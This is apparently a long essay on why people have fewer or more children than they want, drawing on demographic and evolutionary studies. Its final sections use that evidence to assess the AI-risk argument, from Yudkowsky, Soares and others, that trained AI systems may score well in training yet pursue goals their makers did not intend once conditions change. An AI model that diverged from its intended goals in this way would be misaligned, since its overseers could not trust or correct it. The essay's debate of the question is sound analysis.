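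Infertility is the clearest case of people being unable to have a child they want. Doctors and survey researchers usually identify it by asking whether a couple has tried to conceive without success, so almost everyone they count as infertile wanted a child at the time. People who have never tried may be infertile without knowing it.

*Infertility and Unrealized Ideal Family Size* (Lazzari and Beaujouan, 2026) compared the number of children people considered ideal for themselves with the number they had, using the Generations and Gender Survey in ten low-fertility countries. Up to half of men and women ended their reproductive years wishing they had had more children. People who had experienced infertility were more likely to fall short of their ideal, and the difference was larger for women and for childless people.

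| Number of children | Increase in the likelihood of falling short, men | Increase in the likelihood of falling short, women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 26% |
| One | 12% | 19% |

These increases are fairly small, because many people without any history of infertility also fell short. If 30 per cent of childless women had experienced infertility and 60 per cent of the others fell short, a 26 per cent increase would mean that about 76 per cent of the infertile women fell short. Infertility would then account for only about 7 per cent of all shortfalls among childless women, or about 12 per cent if the increase were 26 percentage points. Infertility therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason people fall short, although it may be the most painful one.

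Delay also causes some infertility. A woman who first tries to conceive at 40 and fails may be infertile because of her age, though she would have conceived easily at 30. Doctors would record infertility, but the underlying cause would be whatever made her wait, such as her job, her finances or her search for a partner.

Health problems can also make people less likely to plan for a child without making them want one less. In Broussard's study, women who had been treated for conditions such as endometriosis or fibroids were about as likely as other women to want a baby, but their odds of intending to have one were 45 per cent lower. Women who had lost a pregnancy in the past five years had more than three times the odds of wanting a baby. Most had been pregnant in their late thirties or forties, so many of them probably wanted a child before the loss.

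### The revealed-preference objection

A sceptic can reply that people's actions are better evidence than their explanations. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Most couples who use contraception could conceive if they stopped, so the sceptic concludes that those who keep using it for years want other things, such as money, careers or free time, more than another child. Survey answers are weaker evidence on this view, because a woman who tells an interviewer that she wants three children doesn't have to raise a third. Beth therefore has no unmet wish, since she could have had a second child and preferred her job.

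This is a strong objection to UNFPA's conclusion. Parents in poorer countries, and in the same countries a century ago, have raised more children on much less money. When South Koreans say they cannot afford a child, most probably mean that they could not have one and also keep the life they want for themselves and the children they have. That is a preference, even if a reasonable one.

People who want children can end up without them through a series of reasonable decisions to wait. Suppose a woman of 30 values having a child at 100 points and each year of waiting at 3, because it helps her career. Suppose each year she waits, up to the age of 36, also lowers her chance of ever having a child by two percentage points. Waiting a year gains her 3 points and loses her 2 on average, so it makes sense to wait. If 100 women reason this way for six years, about 12 who would otherwise have had a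 child will not have one, though each valued a child more than 30 times as much as a year's delay. Their choices show that they would accept a small risk of childlessness for a modest gain, not that they preferred to be childless.

Real people, like the young Germans who missed one target and set another, probably judge the risk less well than these women. Someone who believes next year will be as good as this one will wait longer than she would if she knew the odds.

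Postponement only partly answers the objection. If the same woman had valued a child at 1,000 points, she would have lost 20 points on average and gained 3 for each year she delayed, so she would not have waited. People who repeatedly put off having a child therefore do not want one above everything else. This is evidence against an overriding drive to reproduce, but not against a moderate evolved wish that allows for waiting. Choices about birth spacing would have favoured that kind of wish.

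Choices also reveal preferences only among the options people have. Anna had no option of a second child, and a woman whose husband refuses cannot choose one on her own. For this reason, Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway write of "competing contingencies and preferences" rather than the usual "competing preferences". They point out that a career often conflicts with children only because childcare is expensive or because men do little at home. If Beth had lived where childcare was cheap, she might have kept her job and had a second child without wanting either more than she does now.

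Differences between countries support this reply. Beaujouan and Berghammer expected infertility to have about the same effect everywhere, so they looked to work, family policy and norms to explain why women in some countries fell much further short. In Spain, 18 per cent of people aged 25 to 49 were unemployed in the late 1990s, when women born in the early 1970s were in their twenties, and only 44 per cent of mothers with children under 15 had jobs. In Portugal, unemployment was 5 per cent and 73 per cent of mothers worked. Spanish women fell short by more than 0.6 children on average, and Portuguese women by much less. If the gap reflected only a taste for other things, that taste would have had to be much stronger in Spain than in Portugal. Jobs are not the whole explanation, though, because unemployment in the Baltic states was 11 to 13 per cent and women there fell short by less than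 Spanish women.

People also act, to some extent, on the desires they report in surveys. Their stated intentions predict births, and some people who want a child pay heavily for fertility treatment.

### How far can researchers tell the cases apart?

By a rough calculation from Broussard's figures, about 16 of every 100 American women in their forties wanted a baby. Of those 16, roughly nine were sterile, three were not sterile and intended to have a baby, and four were not sterile but did not intend to have one.

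The nine sterile women seem to be in Anna's situation, but most sterile women in the survey had had an operation. Some needed it for medical reasons, and others chose it because they wanted no more children, so some of them decided they wanted more only after it was too late. The four who wanted a baby without intending one seem to be in Beth's situation, though a few may have thought they were too old.

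The 16 do not include women like Clara. In the generation that Morgan and Rackin studied, 35 in every 100 women had fewer children than they had intended when young. If the same was true of the women in Broussard's study, at least 19 of the 35 no longer wanted a baby by their forties. That is more than half, compared with the 13 per cent who told UNFPA that they had changed their minds. But the 19 would include women who gave up after years of trying or after a divorce, so 19 is an upper estimate of how many changed their minds freely, and only if the two generations were alike.

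The evidence for the role of money is clearer. Broussard compared women with the same number of births and similar reproductive health, and found that those on low incomes had 1.6 times the odds of wanting a baby and 2.1 times the odds of being bothered not to have one, but were not clearly more likely to intend to have one. This is what one would expect if a lack of money had outweighed their wish for a child. However, the women were in their forties, and their incomes may have been different at 30, when most of them would have been deciding whether to have children.

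Singh's panel comes closest to following a person's wish for a child from beginning to end, but its question about a realistic age at first birth mixes what people want with what they expect. A man who says 35 and later says 40 may want a child as much as ever, or he may be losing interest and unwilling to say so. To tell which, interviewers would have to ask each year how much he wants a child, whether he and a partner are trying for one and, if not, what would have to change before they tried.

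## Do people want children, or as many descendants as possible?

People who have fewer children than they wanted usually had one or two when they had hoped for two or three. Hardly any had hoped for eight, although most couples in wealthy countries could keep eight children alive. The Institute for Family Studies notes that some women now answer questions about ideal family size with "as many as you want", but this leaves the number to each couple and doesn't express a wish for as many as possible. Aiming for two or three children would maximise descendants only if small families left more descendants in the long run than large ones.

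### How a smaller family could leave more descendants

Parents have limited food, time and money, so each extra child leaves less for the others. Biologists call this the quantity-quality trade-off, where "quality" means a child's chances of surviving and reproducing. Low (2024), in *A Biologist's Perspective on Human Evolutionary Demography*, traces the idea to Charles Darwin, who wrote in 1871 that fertility cannot keep rising because large numbers of young either wear out their parents or end up smaller, weaker or less well fed.

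If a couple has *n* children and each leaves *q* descendants on average, the couple leaves *n* × *q*. Having five children instead of four raises *n* by a quarter, so the couple leaves more descendants unless *q* falls by a fifth or more. The hypothetical figures below show how the number of births that leaves the most descendants depends on conditions.

| Births | Share who survive, hard conditions | Children raised | Share who survive, safe conditions | Children raised |
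|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 1.7 | 99% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 75% | 3.0 | 99% | 4.0 |
| 6 | 60% | 3.6 | 99% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 40% | 3.2 | 99% | 7.9 |

In the hard conditions, a woman with six births raises more children than a woman with eight. In the safe conditions, more births always mean more children raised, so a small family could leave more descendants only if growing up in a large family made people much less likely to have children themselves.

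Large families did have disadvantages in the past. Among 21,684 couples who married in Utah between 1860 and 1895, parents with more children tended to die sooner, especially mothers, and their later-born children were less likely to survive.

Mace (2014), in *When not to have another baby*, argues that natural selection can favour having fewer children if existing children or other relatives gain enough from it. Menopause may be an example. Women lose their fertility decades before they die, and in many societies a child is more likely to survive if its mother's mother is alive. An older woman may also do better not to compete with her son's wife for the household's food, because she is related to her daughter-in-law's children, while her daughter-in-law is not related to any children the older woman might have. Inheritance may also favour smaller families. Ethiopian farmers with land to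 pass on are more likely to use contraception, as we would expect if dividing a farm among many heirs left none of them able to support a family.

Mace thinks siblings may compete for their parents' attention even more in wealthy societies. She and David Lawson found that British children with many siblings received much less of their parents' time, were shorter and did worse in exams, despite free schools and health care. But she leaves open whether these disadvantages reduce the number of descendants.

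Evolutionary researchers disagree about whether small families eventually leave more descendants than large ones. Some argue that they do after several generations, because educated, wealthy children pass on their advantages. Kaplan and colleagues argue that they do not. Among foragers, wealth was mostly food, and well-fed women conceived more easily, so prosperity led to more births without anyone deciding to have them. Money does not affect the body in this way, but people still invest heavily in their children's skills when the returns look good. In a modern economy the returns keep looking good, so parents keep investing more in fewer children even when this no longer increases their number of descendants.

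According to Low, Thai parents described something like this to researchers. They discussed how many children they could afford to put through secondary school, and families shrank from eight to ten children to about two. Low says this took about ten years, but national birth rates fell more slowly, from about six children per woman in the 1960s to about two by 1990.

### Did small families catch up?

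Hillard Kaplan and three colleagues tested whether men who have fewer children end up with more grandchildren, using interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. They reported in 1995 that men with fewer children had better educated children with higher incomes, but that the men with the most children had the most grandchildren. They did not count later generations, so the study could not show whether the advantages of a small family led to more descendants later.

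Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, traced 13,672 people born at the university hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009. The original group had 1.7 children on average, compared with 3.2 for their parents.

People from families of one or two children had better school marks, more education and higher incomes than people from families of seven or more, even when their parents had the same social position. Their children and grandchildren also did better, but the effect faded. Family size explained 2.0 per cent of the differences in education among the original group, 1.1 per cent among their children and 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren. Richer families gained the most from having few children.

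Couples who had fewer children did not gain more descendants. To match a couple with seven children, a couple with two would need each child to leave three and a half times as many descendants as each of the seven. In Uppsala, people from families of seven or more each left slightly more descendants than people from families of one or two, by 0.12 standard deviations.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated how many copies of a person's genes future generations would inherit. For each living descendant, they multiplied the number of children that person could still expect to have by the share of genes inherited from the original ancestor, which is a half for a child and a quarter for a grandchild. The total rose almost linearly with the ancestor's number of children and did not level off even for the largest families. The number of children that would have left the most descendants was therefore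 far above 1.7.

A twin study is consistent with this. *Researchers find genetic link between number of children and grandchildren produced* (Yirka, 2014) describes a study of twins born from 1915 to 1929, which found a genetic link between how many children and how many grandchildren people had. The original paper's title describes the genetic correlation as "perfect". If genes for having many children had also led to children who reproduced less, the correlation should have been weaker.

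However, the couples who had many children may have been those best able to raise them. In Low's example, a small female beetle must choose between laying a few large eggs and many small ones, but a very large female can lay many large eggs. If healthy Swedish couples had six children while frail ones stopped at two, the records would show no trade-off, even if the frail couples would have struggled with six. Uppsala is also only one part of one country, which has a generous welfare state. But the hidden disadvantage of having another child would have to be very large for 1.7 to be the best number of children, since nearly every child survived.

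So most people in these studies did not have the number of children that would have left the most descendants, and people with small families did not make up the difference in later generations. This is good evidence against a desire to maximise descendants, though not against a desire for some children.

### More children than they want: the Tsimane

People who want two children but have 1.7 on average have fewer than they want, even though they want few. In some societies, people want more children than Europeans do and have even more than they want. The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia farm, hunt, fish and gather, and no woman in the study described here regularly used modern contraception.

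McAllister, Gurven and colleagues (2012), in *Why Do Women Have More Children Than They Want?*, asked 305 Tsimane women aged 15 to 45 how many children would be best for them "so that you can live well". The women's average answer was 4.62, and the average among the 216 husbands interviewed was 5.52. The total fertility rate was 9.1 births per woman, almost twice the women's ideal.

That comparison exaggerates the excess. The fertility rate counts every birth, but about 13 per cent of Tsimane babies die in infancy, and a woman who gives four as her ideal probably means four living children. Among women aged 30 and over, the number of living children exceeded the ideal by 2.5 near the market town of San Borja, and by 0.7 in the riverside villages. These figures are probably too low, because some of the women will have more children and because women rarely named an ideal below the number they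 already had.

Young women near the town wanted the fewest children and were on course to have the most.

| Villages | Ideal number, women under 25 | Total fertility rate | Babies who die in infancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near town | 3.0 | 9.6 | Under 10% |
| Remote forest | 4.3 | 8.0 | Up to 25% |

McAllister and colleagues tested whether husbands were the reason women had more children than they wanted. Near the town, husbands and wives wanted about the same number and both had more than that, so husbands were not the reason there. Better health explains part of the pattern. Women near the town began menstruating about ten months earlier and had more body fat, and women with more fat were more likely to exceed their ideal family size.

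The team also found that schooling did little to improve a Tsimane family's prospects, but a large family still brought respect. When asked to name a model woman in their village, 46 per cent of respondents chose one of two sisters who each had more children than average for their age. Women may therefore want the standing that comes with a large family even if they think a smaller one would be easier to live with.

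Women's wishes had some effect on births, but the effect varied from place to place. Near the Catholic mission, 83 per cent of women who wanted more children gave birth within about three years, compared with 38 per cent of those who already had more than their ideal. In the riverside villages, the figures were 54 and 32 per cent. Near the town and in the forest, the difference was small or went the other way. McAllister and colleagues suggest that women in some villages know more about herbal methods of preventing births. But the groups near the mission had just over 20 women each, and the women who wanted more children were probably younger and so more fertile.

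If Tsimane parents' ideal family size were the number of children they could raise well, children born beyond that number should do worse. *Child nutritional status among births exceeding ideal family size* examined 638 Tsimane children under six and found no sign that those born beyond their parents' ideal were less well nourished. These children might still suffer in other ways later, but this evidence suggests that Tsimane parents, like Swedish ones, want fewer children than they could raise.

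If the number of children people want had evolved to control family size, births should come close to that number. But Europeans have about five-sixths of the children they want, and Tsimane women at current rates have about twice as many as they want. Where women have little control over conception, selection would do little to adjust the number they want, as the indirect-motive account predicts. The Tsimane excess is not evidence against a desire for a first or second child, since Tsimane women want several. The Tsimane are also a poor guide to ancient conditions, because their population grows by about 3 per cent a year, enough to double in about 23 years, and no ancestral population could have kept up that rate for long.

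### How far would people's wishes take them?

The 70 populations that Sear and colleagues describe as having natural fertility averaged 6.1 births per woman. The table compares that average with the number of children people want and have in three wealthy countries. The comparison can show how much of the difference between past and present birth rates comes from people having fewer children than they want.

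| Women | Wanted or intended | Had | Unmet wish | Natural fertility minus births they had | Unmet wish as a share of that difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, born early 1970s | 1.95 | 1.67 | 0.28 | 4.43 | 6% |
| United States, born 1957–64 | 2.22 | 1.97 | 0.25 | 4.13 | 6% |
| Norway, born late 1960s | 2.46 | 2.08 | 0.38 | 4.02 | 9% |

If Austrian women had had every child they wanted, they would have closed only 6 per cent of the gap between their actual fertility and natural fertility. In Spain and Italy, where women had over 0.6 fewer children than they wanted, the figure would be at least 13 per cent, assuming they had about 1.4 children on average. In all these countries, most of the gap exists because people want small families.

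Counting births exaggerates the difference between past and present family sizes, because many children in the past died young. If 47 per cent of children died before adulthood, close to the estimate for hunter-gatherer and historical societies, a woman with 6.1 births would have raised about 3.2. Measured against 3.2, the unmet wish makes up about 18 per cent of the difference in Austria and 34 per cent in Norway. Death rates in many of the 70 populations were probably lower than 47 per cent, so the true shares are likely to lie between these figures and those based on births.

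### A child of one's own

Fertility medicine and adoption let people separate passing on their genes from raising a child. Someone who wanted only one would not care about the other, but people's choices suggest that most want both.

Until the 1990s, a couple in which the man had very few working sperm usually had to use a donor's. In 1992, doctors in Brussels reported the first pregnancies from a technique called ICSI, which injects a single sperm into an egg. Donor insemination is cheap and simple. ICSI costs far more, and the woman must take hormones and have her eggs collected, but the man can be the genetic father. In Britain, donor inseminations fell steeply over the next decade. Many couples were evidently willing to pay more, and to put the woman through a harder treatment, for a child related to both of them. Some may also have wanted to avoid involving a stranger or having to tell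 the child about one.

The preference for genetically related children has limits. For women over about 42, one round of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) with their own eggs has about a one in twenty chance of producing a baby, while a transferred embryo from a younger donor's egg leads to a birth nearly half the time. Most American IVF patients in their late forties use donor eggs. By that stage, they would rather give birth to a child with no genetic link to them than have no child. Pregnancy may make this easier to accept, since for almost all of human history a woman who gave birth to a baby was its genetic mother.

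The rarity of adoption is only weak evidence that people want genetic descendants rather than children, because few babies are available in wealthy countries, and agencies screen applicants and can take years to place a child. In the Pacific islands, where adoption was traditionally common, the anthropologist Joan Silk found in 1980 that most adopters were close relatives of the child. This fits a preference for genetic kin, although birth parents may also have trusted relatives more than strangers.

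People can love a child who is not genetically theirs. Laura Hamilton and colleagues (2007) found that American couples who adopted spent at least as much time and money on their children as couples raising their genetic children. But Mace reports that British ten-year-olds, particularly boys, were slightly shorter if they lived with a stepfather than if they lived with both genetic parents. This may be because a stepfather usually wants a relationship with the mother, while adoptive parents have gone to great trouble to get a child. Family break-up could also explain the difference.

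### What people endure to have a child

Fertility treatment is some of the best evidence that people can badly want a child before they have one. A round of IVF in the United States usually costs $15,000 or more, many patients need several, and some never have a baby. In a 2026 RealClearWire opinion column, *Too Many Sperm, Too Few Families*, the infertility specialist Joe McIlhaney recalls women whose lives were consumed by multiple operations and rounds of IVF. A 1993 study by Alice Domar and colleagues found that infertile women were about as anxious and depressed as patients with cancer or heart disease.

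These patients can't be acting only on sexual desire, and those without children can't be acting on love for a child they already have. But they include the people who want children most, so their behaviour shows how strong the wish can be, not how strong it usually is. Fear of disappointing a partner or parents can also keep people in treatment. In a 2004 Swedish study, more than half of the couples who had not had a baby stopped before using all their publicly funded rounds, often because of the emotional strain.

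The choices IVF patients make after successful treatment are a good test of whether they want as many descendants as possible. IVF often leaves spare embryos, which clinics can freeze. By giving these to another couple, parents could have more genetic children without having to raise them. Anne Lyerly and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,020 American patients with frozen embryos. About half were very likely to use them to have a baby themselves and about a fifth were very likely to give them to research, but at most 7 per cent were very likely to give them to another couple. Many parents dislike the idea of their child growing up in a family they don't know, and this concern for the child outweighs any wish for another descendant.

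### Donors and men with a hundred children

Sperm donation lets men have many descendants with little effort. British law allows up to ten families to use one donor's sperm. If ten families had an average of 1.5 children each, the donor would have 15, seven or eight times as many as a father of two, without raising any of them. Yet clinics pay donors or cover their expenses, and Britain imports much of its donor sperm. If men wanted descendants above all, they would compete to donate and might pay for the chance. Egg donors undergo hormone injections and a minor operation, and in the United States they usually receive several thousand dollars.

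Low pay and few donors do not prove that men have no interest in having children they don't know. Sperm banks reject most applicants, and a study of nearly 12,000 applicants to a Danish-owned bank found that it accepted fewer than 4 per cent. But more than half of those applicants withdrew or stopped replying, and most men never apply. Some donors say they like the idea of passing on their genes, but for most men that idea is not appealing enough to justify a few visits to a clinic.

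A few men have very large numbers of children. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer, a sperm donor with at least 550 children, to stop donating. McIlhaney's column describes Pavel Durov, a Russian billionaire who says his sperm has produced at least 100 children in 12 countries, and Xu Bo, a Chinese billionaire who claims more than 100 children through surrogacy in the United States. Sear and colleagues mention historical accounts of powerful men who fathered close to 1,000.

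These men may not have wanted the same thing. Rulers with hundreds of wives and concubines could have had that many children simply because they wanted sex. Durov says he is helping relieve a shortage of good sperm donors. Xu talks of founding a dynasty, which suggests he wants children he can claim as his, much like the man in Aarssen and Altman's theory who wants a son to carry on his name. Of these motives, only the wish for a dynasty is clearly a desire for many descendants.

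Very few people who could afford to have 100 children do so. A surrogate birth in the United States costs roughly $150,000, so 100 would cost about $15 million. Several hundred thousand people in the world have fortunes of at least $30 million, and almost all of them have ordinary-sized families. Law, reputation and their partners' wishes may restrain some of them. But rich people go to great lengths to get around such obstacles to pay less tax, and they rarely do the same to have a hundredth child, or even a tenth.

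## Does the unmet wish for children refute the claim that evolution gave people only proxies?

Most people want a few children, and almost nobody wants as many as possible. Some writers on AI risk take this as a warning about machines. They argue that natural selection kept the genes that left the most copies for hundreds of millions of years, yet the result was people who use contraception and care about many other things. Engineers build AI systems in a seemingly similar way, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until the system scores well on some measure. A system might therefore score well throughout training without valuing what the engineers meant to reward, and might pursue something else once its circumstances changed.

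Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the biological part of this argument in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). He wrote that human taste buds suit a past of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, and that they work the same way now that chocolate is cheap. He and Nate Soares applied the idea to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they reject the hope that engineers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with a friendly AI. The economist Robin Hanson, paraphrasing the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), wrote that it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception.

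Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, set the argument out in three steps in order to attack it:

1. Evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness.
2. Humans did not end up pursuing genetic fitness. They use contraception, for example.
3. So even if engineers optimise an AI for something such as human values, they should not expect it to pursue that thing.

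The wish for children fits poorly with the claim that evolution gave people only proxies. A desire for ice cream has little to do with reproduction, but a couple who long for a baby want something very close to what selection favoured.

### Children or fitness

"Evolution gave people only proxies" can mean either that no evolved motive has children as its object or that none has genetic fitness as its object. A striker who loves scoring wants goals directly, but his love of scoring is only a proxy for winning, and his team can lose when he shoots instead of passing. In the same way, a person can want a child directly, even though that desire is only a proxy for genetic fitness.

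The indirect-motive account, which holds that desire for sex and love of the newborn were enough to ensure reproduction, requires the claim that people evolved no direct desire for children. The argument about AI requires only the claim that they evolved no desire for genetic fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares count "family and children" among the proxies that people care about, so they use "proxy" more broadly than the biologists who doubt that people evolved a wish for a baby. Many disputes over whether people "really" want to reproduce arise because one side attacks the first claim while the other defends the second.

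Evolutionary psychologists mostly accept that humans aren't fitness maximizers. According to a comment on Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, researchers until the 1980s often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise fitness, though few thought animals actually decide this way. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby then replaced this model with one of specialised adaptations that track things associated with fitness in the past, such as food, mates, kin and offspring. Because these include offspring, the standard view leaves room for an evolved wish for children.

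### The DNA thought experiment

In *So aren't humans "aligned" with natural selection after all?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that many people want kids. They write that people compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for chances to donate to sperm or egg banks, even though the banks pay donors. Most tyrants did not use their power to have thousands of children. Many people prize having children, but hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. The behaviour of donors, IVF patients and the very rich supports this, but it is not evidence against an evolved wish for two or three children.

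Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the more hopeful argument that if people ended up caring a little about having children, AIs might end up caring a little about people. They reply that a motive which merely overlaps with fitness will drift further from it as technology improves. They ask readers to imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. It makes the person immune to every illness and extends healthy life, with no side effects and no change of personality. They expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, that others would hold out at first, and that almost everyone would eventually have it. This would show that people like having children and families but do not much care about propagating DNA.

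Soares asked a similar question in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). If your children were going to move from biology to silicon, would you protest that this destroyed almost all the value at stake? He also described a harsher bargain in which you die now and something made from your atoms works as hard as possible to spread your genes. A being that cared only about fitness would accept at once, but he expected his readers to find the offer abhorrent.

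Nobody has run the DNA experiment, so its result is a forecast, but a weaker version already happens. After a bone-marrow transplant, a child's blood cells carry the donor's DNA, and the chemotherapy given beforehand often leaves the child infertile. Parents agree to this to save the child's life. Their choice shows that they value the child they have above future grandchildren, though a child who died would not have given them grandchildren either.

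Another limitation of the experiment is that parents lose nothing they could notice, since the treated child keeps its personality and presumably its resemblance to its father. Couples who choose ICSI over donor sperm seem to care about a biological link, but they may value it because it gives them a child who takes after both of them, which the treatment would preserve. A harder test would add a treatment that kept the DNA but gave the child the looks and temperament of a stranger. If most parents refused that treatment and accepted the original one, they would care about heredity but not about DNA itself.

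*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, uses this as an objection. "Gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, and selection acts on the unit of heredity. Animals could easily carry several extra copies of their genome in every cell, but they would gain nothing by it, and human red blood cells have no nuclear DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people may care about passing on some of their traits, and the essay argues that this is what passing on genes means.

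This is a good reply to the DNA version of the argument, but its strength depends on what the grandchildren inherit, which the thought experiment leaves open. If the new machinery passes on the family's traits, a parent who accepts the treatment has given up very little that selection ever favoured. If the grandchildren come from a standard design, the family line has ended biologically. Even in the first case, the thought experiment does not show that people want fitness. A mother who hopes that her two children will have her sense of humour feels no need to pass it on to twenty.

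Past selection cannot settle whether DNA-free descendants would count as success, because traits and DNA were always passed on together. Katja Grace made the most generous case for humanity in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2023). She argued that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever goes on existing, and that a species that might one day settle other galaxies seems strangely well suited to that. Commenters objected that selection rewards a gene's share of the population, not the survival of the species. One added that "genes made of DNA" and "genes made of anything" fit the history equally well, so neither is the correct reading.

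Soares had already accepted that evolution cannot want anything, and argued that this makes matters no better for AI. If the criterion that shaped a mind is ambiguous, the mind may settle on an interpretation its makers would hate, and nothing in its history will show that the interpretation is wrong. This argument is stronger than the one about sperm banks because it does not depend on how many children people want.

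Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a few people may care deeply about spreading their genes, but they suspect that some of them mainly enjoy beating the competition and would compete just as happily over children who had no DNA. Xu Bo's wish to found a dynasty looks like a competitive motive of this kind. In a useful reply to *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a rebuttal to Soares, a reader argued that parents mostly care about their children for the children's own sake, whatever that care evolved to do. The essay's writer later retitled it *Deprecated* and admitted to being confused about what counts as a maximiser.

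### Cannell's case that evolution succeeded

Jacob Cannell, who writes on AI and the brain, rejects the view that evolution failed. In 2023 he argued that human evolution is a case of successful alignment, meaning that it produced minds that did what it selected for. Measuring success by the number of copies of human genes, he estimated that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species. That is about the right order of magnitude for chimpanzees, since there are some 8 billion people and probably a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

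Cannell argues that if intelligence regularly broke the link between minds and reproduction, species would have become intelligent, lost interest in having young and died out. Humans could not have observed this happening to themselves, but they might have found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants, and they have found none.

Cannell also holds that people do want to reproduce, to varying degrees, and always have. He argues that a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing fitness as explicitly as anyone could before 1964, when biologists defined inclusive fitness, which also counts the gene copies a person's relatives pass on. He points to noble families' obsession with bloodlines, and mentions that he was about to have a planned child himself for reasons he could not yet fully put into words. In his view, a mind that calculated fitness directly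 would have been a bad design, and evolution relied on several overlapping motives instead. If most of them failed, the genes of people who consciously wanted descendants would spread.

Cannell's reliance on population size is the weakest part of his case. Selection raises a gene's share of the population, which can grow while the population shrinks. Suppose everyone would raise two children without a certain gene, but its carriers take food from the others, so that carriers raise 1.9 children and non-carriers 1.8. The gene spreads every generation while the population falls, so selection is working even though it has failed by Cannell's measure.

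A large population does not show that people wanted children. The population grew from about 1 billion in 1800 to 8 billion in 2022 mainly because fewer children died. Couples who wanted only sex, and loved whatever babies arrived, would have produced the same growth once sanitation and vaccines kept their babies alive. Cannell's Sumerian is better evidence of motives, but he and the promises to Abraham in Genesis both come from settled societies, where custom could explain the wish for children.

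Cannell has a stronger case against arguments about the future. His critics say that humans would abandon their DNA if they could, so evolution will have failed in the end. He answers that this has not happened, and that a prediction about what advanced technology will do to humanity can't be evidence for itself. The argument about DNA has this problem, but the argument about contraception doesn't, because billions of people have already used it.

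Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who debated the point with Cannell, pictured two extremes, one in which nobody cares about children or kin at all and another in which men pay their life savings to donate sperm. Real people fall between the two, so one side can call them a success and the other a failure while both agree on the facts. In his reading, the Sumerian wanted something about as close to fitness as one could reasonably hope for, though whether that is close enough remains an open question.

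### Sotala's moths

Sotala thinks the mistake is in the first step, that evolution optimised people for fitness. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and has 100 moths, with 60 per cent of their copies of a colour gene being the pale version. The breeder uses all 36 of the moths with two pale copies, three-quarters of the 48 with one, and half of the 16 with none. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the result is as follows.

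- Pale version: from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45
- Dark version: from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5
- Share of pale copies in the next generation: 5,400 ÷ 8,000 = 67.5 per cent

The breeder was breeding for paleness, not fitness, and the pale version's higher fitness measures how strongly he favoured it. Sotala argues that the calculation is the same when birds do the choosing. In nineteenth-century England, soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, and they became common. When the air cleared, the pale ones returned. Selection favoured first one colour and then the other, not a single trait called fitness.

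If so, the right question about humans is whether they still pursue the things selection favoured in them, and Sotala thinks they largely do. They want sex, they care for their children, and most of them have or want children. He denies that evolution ever relied on sexual desire alone, because a baby whom nobody looks after soon dies, and parents in some foraging societies did let newborns die. Children are a greater burden to foragers than to farmers, and foragers have fewer. People may therefore have evolved a way of weighing children against other goods that leads to large families on farms and small ones elsewhere. Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers, in which case this weighing still works as it always did.

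Sotala concludes that evolution is, if anything, weak evidence that AIs will keep the values they acquire in training. Selection gave humans competing goals, and caring for children survived anyway. Engineers could train an AI towards one goal from the start.

His account of infanticide is good evidence that sex alone was not enough, but it concerns love for a newborn rather than an earlier wish for a baby. The comparison with foragers is also doubtful. Forager women may have had fewer children than farmers' wives, but they had enough to sustain their populations, and women in most wealthy countries do not. The small families in Uppsala did not catch up in later generations either. If people still weigh children against other goods as their ancestors did, doing so no longer produces the result that once made it an adaptation.

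Yudkowsky's side can accept nearly everything Sotala says about the moths, because they claim that motives stay the same while surroundings change, and that the consequences can then change enormously. In the discussion that followed, Sotala narrowed the disagreement. He accepts that minds may behave differently from how their training would suggest, by some unknown amount, but rejects the stronger claim that the human record shows a catastrophic divergence. A critic answered that the modest claim is enough for the argument, because abstract motives can produce actions nobody has seen before. People had always feared disease, and for most of history they responded with prayers and herbs, but within two centuries the same fear led to vaccines and the end of smallpox.

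### What the evidence on children can settle

The evidence on how many children people want and have bears very differently on the two claims.

| Evidence | "No evolved motive has children as its object" | "No evolved motive has fitness as its object" |
|---|---|---|
| Longing for a baby before a first birth | Counts against it, unless people learn the longing or infer it from enjoying other people's babies | Fits it, since the longing is for a baby |
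| Having fewer children than wanted | Shows that people have the wish, not where it came from | Hardly bears on it |
| Wanting about two children | Fits it, but also fits a moderate evolved wish | Strongly supports it |
| More young adults wanting no children | Supports it somewhat | Supports it |
| Paying more for a genetically related child | Shows a wish for a child of one's own, evolved or learned | Counts slightly against it |

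The longing for babies that the Brases and the Finnish surveys recorded is the best evidence that the claim about children is false. A defender of the claim can still attribute this longing to upbringing or to the pleasure of holding other people's babies. But that defence concedes an important point, that sexual desire and love of one's own newborn do not cover everything people now feel.

The fertility gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the wish for children is innate. People often have learned wishes that go unmet, so they could want more children than they have, even when nothing in their circumstances rewards the wish, because they learned to want them. If everyone in a society learned that a proper family has three children, but flats were small and expensive and couples stopped at two, demographers would measure a gap of one child. That gap would be larger than any that Beaujouan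 and Berghammer report in Europe, but it would not be evidence that natural selection produced the wish.

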